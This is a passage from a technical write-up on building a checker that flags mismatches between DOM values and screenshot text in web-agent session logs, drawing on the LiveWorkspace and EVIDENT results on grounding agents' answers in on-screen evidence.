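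Suppose there are 1,000 sessions, each with 60 chosen elements spread over 25 steps. OCR has to process 25,000 screenshots, which takes about three hours with Tesseract. If 10% of the elements remain undecided, the model processes 6,000 crops. At an assumed 500 input tokens and 20 output tokens per crop, that costs about $7. If 40% remain undecided, close to the share that the specialised accessibility checker in Flow-A11y left undecided, it costs about $29.

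Reviewers' time costs far more than the model. The earlier estimate for 60 elements gave about four flags per session, or roughly 4,200 in total, which would take a reviewer 70 hours at one minute each. Saving a few dollars on the model makes little sense if doing so adds even a few hundred flags.

Reusing results for elements that haven't changed since the previous step saves computing time as well as review time. Xiao and colleagues found a similar benefit when their system revised a web page over five rounds. Keeping the system's description of the intended design, instead of rebuilding it each round, cut input tokens by 42.7% and output tokens by 15.7%. The final page was also slightly closer to the design.

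Most of this work can be done after the session ends, but the logger has to collect the timestamps, the requested styles, the second DOM capture and any `isVisible` results while the page is open. Otherwise, the checks that need them will return "undecided" for the whole session.

### What a useful flag contains

A reviewer should be able to judge a flag without opening the rest of the log. For the order total, a complete flag might look like this:

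| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Step | 38 of 40, just before the agent pressed "Pay now" |
| Element | Order total, with its position in the window and its node number |
| Structured value | "$49.00" in the DOM before and after the screenshot |
| Pixel value | "$59.00" in readings by two OCR engines |
| Crop | The total and its label, cut from the full-size screenshot |
| Reason | The amounts differ, and the DOM didn't change during the capture |
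| Agent's use | The agent reported a total of $49.00 |
| Versions | Browser, OCR engines and checker |

A program can use the node number to find the element in the snapshot, but a person can't interpret it, so the flag also needs a readable name. The crop should include enough of the surrounding page to show what the number refers to. If the DOM's value changed between captures, the reason given should be that the snapshot was probably stale, so that a reviewer can dismiss the flag much faster.

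LiveWorkspace provides some evidence that listing both values helps a program act on a difference. Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the code for a page that didn't match its intended design and allowed it one round of repairs.

| Information for the model | Differences repaired | Newly faulty elements per page |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot feedback | 34.0% | 14.6 |
| Full descriptions of the intended and current pages | 11.8% | 2.4 |
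| Both descriptions and a list of differences with both values | 46.3% | 4.9 |
| The same, with the probable location in the code | 53.8% | 5.1 |

The model repaired nearly four times as many differences when it received a list of them along with the full descriptions, even though the descriptions already contained every difference. This was a code-repair task, so a model reviewing session logs may benefit less. Still, the result is a good reason to give a reviewer a list of differences rather than just two complete records and a note that they disagree somewhere.

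The location was often imprecise. In a manual audit of 250 elements, it led to a usable place in the code for 84.4% of text elements and 60.0% of non-text elements. Including the crop is therefore even more important for flags about icons or pictures than for flags about text.

A flag on the total could pause the agent before it pays if the check runs during the session. When the check runs on the log afterward, it is too late to prevent the purchase, but a developer can correct the report to the user or leave the step out of an evaluation.

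### EVIDENT and the agent's final answer

A flag matters most when the agent relied on the disputed value. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic way to link an agent's answer to its screenshots. It includes 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed the facts the agent would have to see on screen to answer reliably. For example, an agent recommending furniture for overnight guests in a small flat has to confirm that somebody can sleep on it.

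After the agent finishes, a vision-language model judges the session in three stages:

1. It copies the visible text from every screenshot, marks unreadable parts as unclear, and describes icons, badges and pictures.
2. It divides the agent's answer into claims, then matches each claim and each required fact with the extracted evidence.
3. It decides whether that evidence explicitly supports them. General knowledge and plausible guesses don't count.

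The opening stage, which Nam and colleagues call "screenshot OCR", is a prompt to the model rather than a separate OCR engine. It tells the model to replace slightly corrupted text with the most plausible Korean product name and to note the uncertainty. A consistency checker should omit this instruction, which helps with understanding a page but could hide a real difference in spelling.

The results are cumulative percentages of tasks. An answer counts in the last column only if it completed the task, the agent saw all the required facts, and the evidence supported all of the answer's main claims.

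| Agent's model | Language | Completed the task | Also saw the required facts | Also made only supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | English | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Korean | 81.3% | 70.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | English | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Korean | 74.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | English | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Korean | 56.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |

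Even for the strongest agent, more than a third of the successful English answers failed at least one evidence test. In one session, an agent waited on Coursera's home page without searching or opening a course, then recommended a data analytics certificate as suitable for beginners. The home page showed the certificate's name but not its difficulty.

The automatic judge was fairly reliable, giving the same verdict as people on 115 of 126 sessions (91.3%). Nam and colleagues also had three people review all 27 Gemini sessions in which the judge had found a successful answer without the required evidence, and all three agreed with it on 25. That is good precision, but the review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't measure how many the judge missed.

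When the model extracted the evidence before judging it, its agreement with people was 89% to 97%, depending on the session's length, compared with 58% to 72% when it judged the screenshots directly. A log checker can do the same by reading each screenshot once, saving the text with its step number, and using the saved text for later comparisons.

In this design, later stages can't recover anything the extraction leaves out. In one session, a product photograph supported an agent's description of a table with a round top and slim legs. The extracted evidence didn't mention those details, and all three judge models Nam and colleagues tried rejected the correct answer. Keeping the crop with each result lets a reviewer check the pixels.

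EVIDENT uses only the pixel record as evidence. The agents in the test also received a text observation at each step, so a claim without support in the screenshots could in principle have come from that text. Adding the structured record would separate cases that EVIDENT's method treats alike:

| Screenshots | Structured record | Likely source of the agent's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support the claim | Supports the claim | Either record |
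| Support the claim | Doesn't contain it | The screen |
| Don't contain it | Supports the claim | Structure-only text |
| Contradict it | Supports the claim | The structure, in conflict with the screen |
| Don't contain it | Doesn't contain it | The model's own knowledge, or an invention |

Suppose the shopping agent reports a total of $49.00, the screenshots show $59.00, and the DOM for that step contains "$49.00". The agent probably copied the total correctly, so the developer should look at the page and the logger. A judge that sees only the screenshots will find the claim unsupported, and the developer might then conclude that the model invented the price and try to fix the model.
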